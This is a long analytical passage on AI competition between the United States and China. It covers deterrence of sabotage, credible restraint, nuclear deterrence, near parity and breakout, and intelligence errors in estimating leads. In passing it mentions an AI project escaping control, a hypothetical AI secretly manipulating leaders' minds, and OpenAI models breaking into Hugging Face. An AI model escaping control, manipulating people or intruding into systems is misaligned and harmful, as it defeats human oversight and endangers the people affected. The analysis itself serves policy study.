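Under denial, a state can defend its facilities, conceal them, strengthen them or build spare capacity. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a threat, but the state must pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. Denial also works less well against attacks that carry little risk for the attacker. A government won't launch an invasion that has a 5% chance of success, but it might try a cyberattack with the same odds if failure had almost no consequences.

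In deterrence by punishment, the state threatens to retaliate. Damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough. Suppose a state at 60 on the earlier scale attacks a rival at 85, the rival responds in kind, and both fall to 50. The attacker has lost 10 points but erased a 25-point disadvantage. Mueller, citing the commentary he wrote with Rehman and Mazarr, compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. Retaliation would therefore have to hurt the attacker outside AI, and a threat to escalate that far is harder to believe. The threat may have no effect if the attacker expects to remain anonymous.

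Reassurance makes not attacking more acceptable to the rival. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war partly because they found the alternative unbearable, and he thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. States could reassure rivals through joint development, exchanges of technology and openness about their intentions. A state could even leave its own data centres open to attack so that its rival felt safer, an idea Mueller takes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025).

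These approaches interfere with each other. A state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them vulnerable as a gesture of good faith. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. Mueller therefore recommends measures with few of these side effects, such as spare capacity and a better ability to identify attackers. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government can do little to prevent such exaggeration, since companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

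Mueller suggests that, rather than attack, China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, learn from the results by espionage, and then put the technology to better use. China would undermine that plan if it sabotaged the laboratories it was copying.

### When a rival can believe in restraint

Reassurance has to overcome the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest think the United States could at least reduce. They argue that a lead endangers a rival mainly if the leader might use it to destroy the rival's independence, which they call "trampling". Britain, for example, is calm about American AI. If China could be equally confident that the United States would not trample it, the American lead would give it much less reason to attack.

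Patell and Guest think the United States would be serving its own interests, not doing China a favour, by giving up an ability it doesn't want to use, because a war with a country of similar strength would do it great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

They consider two ways to make such a promise believable. The first is costly signals, in which the United States accepts a cost to show its intentions or change its incentives. It might "tie its hands" by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Other signals involve a cost that the state bears at the outset, bears in instalments, or partly recovers if it keeps its word. The second is foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible for the United States, so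 that a rival would not have to rely on American goodwill.

Costly signals have the same weaknesses as any American promise. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem," the risk that a penalty will look trivial to a government with overwhelming power. If the United States had to forfeit $300 billion for breaking its word, it would lose roughly 1% of its annual output today, but only 0.1% if AI made the economy ten times as large.

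They also describe a type shift problem. In standard models of signalling, a state has a fixed "type", meaning characteristics that others can't observe directly, such as how aggressive it is. A signal can reveal the type if it requires a sacrifice that an aggressive state would not be willing to make. But a real state's type can change, so a signal that accurately showed America was peaceful in 2026 might be weak evidence of how peaceful it would be if it later acquired overwhelming power.

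Foreclosure guarantees should be less exposed to both problems, since they restrict what a future government can do. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, and using hardware to keep AI systems from gaining certain abilities. They also consider changing personnel, the rules for using AI inside government and the president's war powers, along with more speculative ideas such as escrow and systems that degrade automatically. A rival would want to know that a future government couldn't undo these limits. The strictest limits might also remove abilities the United States needed for defence.

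Most of these measures bind the government, though private companies build the leading American systems. Patell and Guest reply that the government is already buying AI from those companies for military use.

Even in the hardest case, where everyone is certain of American dominance, Patell and Guest think that a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might make restraint credible. The table uses invented figures to show how much a rival's doubts would help. A rival estimates the probability that AI can confer a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain it, and that the United States would use it to trample the rival. The product of these three probabilities is the rival's overall fear of being trampled, and it attacks if that reaches 10%.

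| Case | AI can confer the advantage | The United States obtains it | The United States would abuse it | Overall fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has doubts, no reassurance | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Rival has doubts, some reassurance | 50% | 60% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Rival is sure of American power, no reassurance | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Rival is sure of American power, some reassurance | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

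Reassurance halves the rival's fear in both cases, but it prevents an attack only when the rival doubts that the United States will become dominant. A rival certain of American dominance would hold off only if it believed the chance of abuse was below 10%. The commitment problem returns in full if an overwhelming lead becomes possible and visible, so restraint would work best before then. A rival that expected its weakness to be temporary would be easier to reassure, because the promise would need to hold only until the rival caught up.

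American behaviour could also spoil the effect. Mueller warns that when a state's words and actions conflict, foreigners usually believe the actions. Foreign Affairs urges Washington to use AI breakthroughs to build "durable strategic advantage" before rivals can. If the United States followed that advice while promising never to threaten anyone's survival, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the promise.

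### Pledges with little time left

Both sides would also be tempted to break a mutual promise not to attack. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game that the United States and China play only once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each state gains 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 1 a year if both do. A state that breaks the pledge alone gains 5 that year, and its victim gets nothing. Breaking the pledge once therefore brings an extra 2. If the victim identifies the attacker, cooperation ends and the attacker loses 2 in every later year. With a chance q of being identified and N years of possible cooperation left, keeping the pledge pays when

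2qN > 2, or qN > 1.

If the victim has a one-in-four chance of identifying the attacker, the pledge holds only when more than four years remain. This is one reason Mazarr and Mueller put so much weight on attributing attacks. But even if the victim is certain to identify the attacker, the pledge fails once only one year is left.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Moon, reaches a similar result about a more demanding promise, in which rivals also agree not to race to AGI. Verification becomes less effective as states come to believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish a cheat. Sytsma and Moon suggest preparing arrangements that would make a state's position after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand. These arrangements would face the power shift problem if the cheat became too strong for anyone to penalise.

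They also find that a government can't prove it is keeping such a promise unless it can see what its own AI industry is doing. They recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports, which would benefit a government even without an agreement. Fear of catastrophe also discourages cheating, since a state would suffer from an accident that its own cheating caused. But that fear doesn't deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first and believes it can do so safely.

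### An honest leader with an unsafe project

None of these promises would reassure a rival that feared an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's loss of control as a ground for sabotage in its own right, and a government can sincerely promise not to dominate other countries but still be unable to promise that its AI will obey it. In the example above, reassurance reduced the rival's fear to 7.5%. If the rival also sees an independent 10% chance that the American project will escape control and ruin every country, its total fear is about 17%. Even a perfect promise of restraint would leave it at 10%, which is enough for it to attack.

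Patell and Guest don't claim to solve this, since by an existential threat they mean a threat to a particular country, not to humanity as a whole. Their strategy might still help indirectly. They warn that a frightened government could develop AI recklessly to keep up, and a government that felt safe would have less reason to cut corners, although its companies might do so for profit.

The measures that protect AI projects from sabotage could make an accident harder to stop. If the United States had dispersed and strengthened its data centres, as Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend, a foreign government with good evidence that an American system was out of control would have fewer ways to intervene. It would have to persuade the Americans to shut the system down, who might no longer be able to do so.

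## How much the size of the gap matters: decisive leads and near parity

Supporters of the lead rule assume that a large enough lead in AI would let a state dominate even a nuclear-armed rival. If no lead could do that, a state that fell behind would lose money and influence but keep its independence, and would have much less reason to risk a war. Supporters also assume that a small gap is safe. Some scholars of war believe the opposite, that great powers are most likely to fight when they are nearly equal.

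### Why nuclear weapons blunt a lead

Most of the theory behind the lead rule comes from Fearon's work on commitment problems, but he doubts that AI will shift power between nuclear states enough to matter. In his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence would probably not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up something vital.

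Before 1945, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its neighbours'. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of that of the United States. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. With them, it is fairly safe from invasion, although the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

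A state with a lead in AI could escape this situation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or by building a defence that stopped nearly all of them.

Fearon thinks a disarming strike would be too complicated to trust. The attacker would have to find and destroy all the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that some launcher survives, and one missile could destroy a city. The attacker couldn't rehearse against the real target, so nobody would know whether the 99.9% was right. An AI might produce a better estimate, but a government would have no past cases to check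 it against.

But the failures might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many weapons at once. Such an attack is therefore the most plausible route to a disarming strike. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks, and they could isolate it further if AI made hacking easier.

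He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. A state facing better missile defences could add decoys or use missiles that change course at random, so that no AI could predict their path in advance. It could also deliver its weapons by some other route. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

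A lead could still be useful under these arguments. Fearon expects that the first state to use advanced AI in its armed forces might seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear rival didn't consider vital. For example, China might use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will help defenders more once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. Like Mazarr, he expects a delay between a brilliant design and any real advantage from it.

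Scholars disagree about how much nuclear superiority has helped states in past crises. Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 coercive threats since 1918 and found that nuclear states were no more successful than non-nuclear states at making an opponent give something up. If Kroenig is right, an AI lead that reduced the damage from retaliation might give a government some leverage, even if it fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

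### Where the nuclear argument is weaker

Fearon's case depends on the weaker state having time to respond. Most of his countermeasures already exist in some form, but a new class of submarine takes many years to design and build. If AI research sped up tenfold, a government might have only months to restore a deterrent that had become vulnerable. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence may carry risks, and the quickest repairs can be dangerous. He mentions that a state worried about its communications could program its missiles in advance and send them no further orders, which would make a mistake harder to correct.

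He makes one large exception, for an AI that could secretly manipulate the minds of generals and political leaders, because none of his safeguards would then be reliable. He considers this fanciful, and complains that anyone can defeat any plan by imagining an AI with whatever powers that requires. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how likely the exception is. A government that thought it had a 5% chance of being permanently subjugated might still consider sabotage worthwhile.

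The argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. An AI lead could be decisive against Vietnam or Iran even if it were not against China. But few non-nuclear states could do much to sabotage a leading AI project.

Fearon's conclusion implies that China and the United States have less reason for sabotage. In the earlier example adapted from Powell's model, sabotage was worthwhile only if it prevented a shift of more than 14 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning a war. If both sides' nuclear forces would survive whatever AI could do, the rival's lead might never produce a shift that large. But leaders would have to believe that their forces would survive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising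 its deterrent.

Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger of AI systems acting on their own. His greatest worry is that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons and spread propaganda that destroys public trust. A capability rule might address the weapons, so his chapter is much more damaging to the lead rule than to the capability rule.

### How months could become an overwhelming gap

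In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a decisive gap will open, partly because the United States and China were close in AI. They also thought China could probably steal the leading American model if it wanted to, though AI might later improve the defences against theft.

A commenter defending MAIM accepted that neither side would have much reason for sabotage if the gap were sure to stay small, but argued, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that automated research could widen it. The commenter also counted stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Under the lead rule, theft is an attractive remedy because it doesn't require destroying anything.

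Whether the gap would grow depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the systems become twice as good at research, they work twice as fast. If each doubling of their ability takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.4/2, or 70%, as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling takes twice as much research, the time between doublings stays the same. If it takes 2.6 times as much, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and progress slows.

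The table applies this to two states on the same path, one starting six months after the other. The first doubling takes six months. Each figure is the leader's research ability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 6 months after the leader starts | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 times as much | 2 | 2 | 2 |
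| 2.6 times as much | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The same six-month delay gives the leader a fifteenfold advantage in the top row and a shrinking one in the bottom row. The growth in the top row can't continue for long, because the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first 20 months. Physical limits, or the need for experiments that take time, would slow progress before then, but the advantage might already be enormous. The case for the lead rule depends on growth resembling the top row for at least several doublings, and nobody has established that it does.

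Current figures on automated research don't settle this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only how much work AI has taken over, and a company could hand over nearly all its research to AI and still find each improvement harder to achieve than the last.

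The table also assumes that both states have equal numbers of chips, but *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If AI systems did the research, computing power would limit how many researchers a country had. Two states with equally good models might then be very unequal, because the one with more chips could run far more copies and test more of their ideas.

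So far, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year. One reason is that each improvement in models requires multiplying the computation used, so extra chips bring diminishing returns. Another is that followers learn from the leader. Chinese companies can train their models on the output of American ones (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American companies in these ways.

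A leader could withhold much of this help by keeping its best systems for its own research. Its lead might then widen just as automation began, though a rival could still try to steal the systems.

### The gap in 2026

Several organisations have tried to measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving them the same tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score and records how long Chinese models took to match the best American model's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses a similar approach. Many figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between the two countries.

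CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI collects its findings on how far downloadable models trail. The results below give the lag in months; the two for GLM-5.2 come from comparing release dates.

| Date | Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
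| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, all fields | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | about 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The best estimate of the overall gap between the two countries for most of 2026 is six to eight months, though it may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, suggests that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could extend it to nine months.

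Other measures make the two countries look almost equal. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. DeepSeek's own tests implied that V4 was about two months behind, not eight. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, and two governments could sincerely report very different gaps for the same two models. On one set of mathematics problems, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%, because both could solve nearly everything. On a private test that asked models to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

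A lag in months is a poor guide to how much better the leading model is. CAISI estimates a level for each model, as if the models were students taking an exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times better, so if DeepSeek V4 could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. On the hardest tasks, a gap that large can mean that one model rarely succeeds while the other routinely does.

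Cyber tests from July show the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the two best public American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results exaggerate what the models could do against a well-protected target.

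A lead of this size hasn't let the United States dominate China, which is evidence that a half-year gap is not decisive at the present rate of progress, but little evidence about a period of much faster progress. It is also hard to set the lead rule's margin in months. A six-month margin would have given China grounds for sabotage during much of the time since 2023. China would never have had grounds under a two-year margin, but that might be too long to wait if automated research began.

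In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks fear of losing a race to China makes people seize on any sign that China is catching up, regardless of test results. A similar fear in Beijing could make any American lead look decisive.

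### Does equality keep the peace?

Balance-of-power theory favors near parity. If two states are equally strong, neither can expect to win a war, so neither starts one, whereas a state with a large advantage may be tempted to use it. If the theory is right, the risk of war between states is lowest when the gap is too small to trigger the lead rule.

Power transition theory predicts the opposite. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski developed it in the 1950s, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They describe international politics as a hierarchy in which the strongest state sets most of the rules. A much weaker state can't challenge those rules, and the strongest has no need to fight over them. War becomes likely when a rising state that dislikes the rules becomes about as powerful as the strongest. Organski and Kugler counted two states as roughly equal once the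 weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's power, which they measured by economic output.

They found that, from the late nineteenth century onward, the leading powers had gone to war with each other only where one was overtaking another, and in about half of those cases. Equality without overtaking had not led to war. But they studied only a handful of major wars, so one or two different judgements about which states were equal could change the result considerably.

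Studies of larger data sets have had mixed results. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) found that a more even spread of power among the great powers was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth. Bremer (1992) compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was more likely when neither had overwhelming superiority, though whether they were neighbours mattered much more.

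Bargaining models help explain the disagreement. Powell argued in the 1990s that the danger of war depends on how closely each state's share of the benefits matches what it could get by fighting, and not on the balance of power alone. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a stake, one holds 80% of it, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stake by fighting. The other state holds 20% but could expect 50% − 10% = 40% from war, so it has a reason to demand more. If the stake were split evenly, neither state would have a reason to demand more. Peace can be just as secure when one state has 80% of both the power and the stake.

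This suggests that the danger in AI comes from reaching parity while the old arrangements remain. If Chinese AI caught up with American AI, Beijing might expect more influence over Taiwan, trade and the rules for technology than it has today. Washington might refuse because it still thought of itself as the leader. The two governments could adjust peacefully, but they would have to agree on how much had changed, and the disputed test scores make that harder.

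### Whether the studies apply to nuclear states

None of the great-power wars used to support power transition theory involved two nuclear-armed states. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have fought each other only in limited conflicts, such as the border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. This record is encouraging, but it is short and includes few pairs of states.

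Robert Rauchhaus (2009) concluded that two states were far less likely to go to war if both had nuclear weapons. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) re-examined the question with different methods and found no significant reduction. Nuclear weapons may still reduce the risk of war between such states, but major wars are so rare that it is hard to separate the weapons' effect statistically from luck and other causes.

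The Cold War doesn't settle the matter either. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States around 1970, and the two never went to war. Balance-of-power theorists can count that as a success, but power transition theorists can answer that the Soviet economy never came close to overtaking the American one, so no transition took place. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy passed the American one in the mid-2010s, though it remains well behind at market exchange rates, and no war has followed so far.

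Economic overtaking usually takes decades, which gives governments time to get used to it, whereas the lead in AI could change hands with one release. So far it hasn't done so since 2023, and every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from then to the end of 2025 came from the United States. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore be new to American leaders, and Burdette and Demelash's ranking of scenarios suggests they might attack to protect their position.

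### Parity by agreement

States have sometimes written the size of an acceptable gap into treaties. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and other large warships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than theirs, which they thought they could hold off, but at 60% it would be 67% stronger. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that Japan would settle for less than 70%. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of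 their islands in the western Pacific.

The Washington treaty ended a costly battleship race, but it limited only the size of large cruisers, not their number, and navies soon competed in building them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited their number too. Many Japanese officers resented both agreements, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

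In late 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70% of the American navy's strength, a ratio Japan had once considered safe. Japan attacked because its planners expected American shipbuilding to cut that ratio to around 30% by 1944. That fits the version of the lead rule based on where the gap is heading, though Japan also faced an American oil embargo and was already fighting in China.

The nuclear agreements of the 1970s tried to establish equality directly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, about 1,600 on land against 1,054, while the United States had more bombers and could put several warheads on one missile. Many in Congress thought the deal favoured Moscow, and Congress asked for equal limits in future agreements. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers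 and heavy bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. They signed a treaty with lower limits in 1979. The Senate never ratified it, but both countries largely observed it for several years.

The limits on launchers shifted the competition to warheads, much as the naval treaty had shifted it to cruisers. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had put many warheads on its large missiles, and some American strategists feared that it could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike, although the submarines would still have survived. An AI agreement that gave each country the same amount of computing power would face a similar problem, because companies could compete by finding more efficient methods. It would also be hard to negotiate, because at a ratio of 16 to one, the United States would have to give up about 94% of its AI computing power to match China.

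The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, allowed each country only two small missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. It protected the vulnerability on which Fearon's argument depends, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. If he is right, two states worried about AI could make themselves safer by keeping their nuclear deterrents reliable than by trying to keep their AI equal.

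### Breakout from near parity

Two states may have equal AI capabilities and still be close to a point where a short burst of progress would put one far ahead. Suppose the United States and China agree not to automate AI research, and one of them secretly breaks the agreement for m months before the other responds. If automation multiplies its research speed by s, it gains (s − 1)m months of progress on its rival. With a fourfold speed-up and three months of secrecy, the gain is nine months.

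Suppose also that a lead of eight months would be decisive. The table shows where each side would stand after its own breakout, if the other side kept its promise.

| Gap before the breakout | If the leader breaks out | If the follower breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Leader 10 months ahead | Follower 8 months ahead |
| 6 months | Leader 15 months ahead | Follower 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | Leader 21 months ahead | Follower still 3 months behind |

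At near parity neither state can yet dominate the other, but either can win a decisive lead by cheating, so each has to worry about the other. With a gap of six months, only the leader can win a decisive lead by cheating, although the follower could still overtake the leader. With a gap of 12 months, the leader already has a decisive lead.

Each government might also cheat out of fear. If it believed its rival was about to automate, it could lose everything by waiting and might gain everything by going first. It would most want to move first just below the threshold, where the decisive step is short. Further away, cheating would take longer, so the other side would have more time to notice.

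The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year from having enough material for a bomb, up from the two or three months that American officials had estimated. The longer period was meant to give other governments time to respond. An AI agreement could aim for a similar delay by stopping both countries well short of automated research. That would look more like a capability rule than a lead rule, even though its purpose would be to preserve a balance.

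The danger is smaller if a lead can't become decisive. A state that broke out would face political consequences for cheating, and its rival might copy the results within months or rely on its own nuclear weapons in the meantime. So the safety of near parity and the danger of a lead both depend on how much advantage a few months can give, which is still an open question.

### Evidence that would settle the two questions

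The most useful evidence about decisive leads would come from a company that had automated most of its research. If it kept the same number of chips and each doubling of its systems' research ability took less time than the last, the outcome in the top row of the earlier table would look much more likely. If each doubling took as long as the last or longer, a lead of a few months would probably stay that size.

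The crackdown on distillation and chip rentals is another test of whether leads in AI can be kept. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right and American companies can stop Chinese ones from following closely, China's lag should grow from about six months towards 13 or 14. If the lag stays near six months despite the restrictions, leads are hard to keep, and Wildeford and Delaney's doubts look stronger.

Evidence about Fearon's argument would concern submarines and mobile launchers more than AI scores. A demonstration that AI could reliably track several well-hidden launchers at once would count heavily against it, but a government with this ability would probably keep it secret. Outsiders might have to watch what nuclear powers did with their own forces instead. If several of them suddenly built more launchers, changed submarine patrols or put more missiles on alert, they might be worried that they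 could no longer hide their weapons, though they could have other reasons for each step.

It will be harder to learn whether near parity is safe, because there is only one pair of leading AI powers and a failure could mean war. The first useful evidence would come if a Chinese model overtook the best American one on independent tests and stayed ahead for several months. Power transition theory predicts that this would lead to more threats and more dangerous crises between the two countries, especially if China was demanding a larger say, while balance-of-power theory predicts more caution on both sides. If the two countries agreed to stop short of automated research, an inspection that uncovered a secret project would be strong evidence that near parity encourages breakout. Several years without such a discovery would be weaker evidence of safety, since inspectors might have missed a project.

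## Whether a lead or a dangerous capability can be known in time

Inspectors can overlook a secret project, and intelligence agencies can misjudge one they know about. Either mistake would lead a government to apply its threshold to incorrect information.

A government that follows the lead rule has to know its own capability level, its rival's, and the margin at which a lead becomes decisive. The capability rule requires it to know the level of every project that might be dangerous, including its own and those in third countries, and the level at which the danger begins. Nobody can measure the decisive margin or the dangerous level today, so a government would have to guess them.

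Comparing two projects can cancel errors or compound them. If a test underrates every model by the same amount, it still measures the gap between two models correctly, but a government using it to compare one model with a fixed level would underestimate that model. However, a government learns about its own laboratories by asking them and about its rival's mostly by spying, so the errors are likely to be unrelated. In that case, if each estimate is typically off by 3.5 points, the gap between them is typically off by about 5.

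A capability is easier to prove than a lead, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. To prove a lead, a government must also show that its rival can't do the same, and the rival may be keeping its best model secret.

### False alarms and missed leads

Suppose the true gap is 10 points and the lead rule calls for action at 15. The weaker state should not act, but it has only an estimate of the gap. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about two-thirds of estimates fall within 5 points of the truth, and 16% are false alarms of 15 or more. If the state makes four independent estimates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

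The same errors can hide a real lead. If the true gap is 20, 16% of single estimates fall below 15. Raising the margin prevents false alarms but makes such misses more common, as the table shows.

| Margin for action | False alarm from one estimate (true gap 10) | At least one false alarm in four estimates | One estimate misses a true gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34% | 82% | 5% |
| 15 | 16% | 50% | 16% |
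| 18 | 5% | 20% | 34% |
| 20 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If a government averaged its four estimates instead of reacting to the highest, and used a margin of 15, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss would each fall to about 2%. This holds only if the estimates are independent, and four agencies that read the same intercepted message have in effect made one estimate. Averaging also takes time, during which the gap may grow.

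If decisive leads are rare, even fairly accurate estimates produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the true gap is 20 in one case out of ten and 10 in the other nine, and an estimate of 15 or more counts as an alarm. Out of 1,000 estimates, 100 would be made when the gap is 20, and about 84 of those would correctly give an alarm. Of the 900 made when the gap is 10, about 143 would give a false alarm, so nearly two alarms in three would be false.

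The leading state has to guess what its rival sees. A leader that knows the true gap is 10 still has reason to worry, because there is a 16% chance that the rival's estimate is at least 15. To bring that chance down to 2%, it would have to limit its lead to 5 points. It could instead show the rival better evidence of the true gap, but a rival that expected deception might not believe it.

The capability rule has similar problems. If the threshold is 80 and estimates have the same typical error, a project at 75 will look dangerous 16% of the time. The threshold is also a guess, and if it too could be off by about 5 points, the chance of getting the comparison wrong rises to 24%.

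### Watching a rival's laboratories

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to monitor each other's AI projects largely through espionage. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this will be harder than they assume. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond before China reached superintelligence.

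Computing power, chips and data centres are the obvious things to watch, but better algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The company had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, which it attributed partly to its algorithms. Mistaken estimates of its abilities were easy to correct because DeepSeek published the model and anyone could test it. If a company kept a similar advance secret, its rivals' estimates would remain wrong.

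Information also goes out of date. Suppose a government takes three months to detect an advance, argue about what it means and decide what to do. By then the rival's project is three months further along, or the equivalent of 30 months if automated research has sped it up tenfold.

AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, many of them spread over several sites, and expects spying to be easier for China than for the United States. American companies' security is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home. One advantage for the United States is that leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly. China, which is behind, may therefore currently know the size of the gap better than the United States does. That should reduce false alarms under the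 lead rule, but Washington could be badly informed if China pulled ahead.

Spying can also increase the tension it is meant to relieve. A spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal from it, so a government that catches one can't be sure whether he was measuring or stealing. A leading state may spread false information to make its progress look slower and avoid sabotage. If its rival expects this, even accurate evidence of slow progress becomes less reassuring.

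AI Frontiers warns that each government might attack first because it expects the other to attack on the basis of a bad estimate. The incentive to strike first is weaker than it was with vulnerable nuclear weapons, because a rival whose data centres were wrecked would still have hackers and missiles to retaliate with.

AI Frontiers recommends that governments track more indicators, including algorithms, data, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. More indicators would help if analysts combined them into one judgement, but they would produce more false alarms, as the four estimates above did, if any one of them could trigger a response.

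### Measurement in 2026

Spies would have to assess capabilities that testers can't measure well even with the developer's help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

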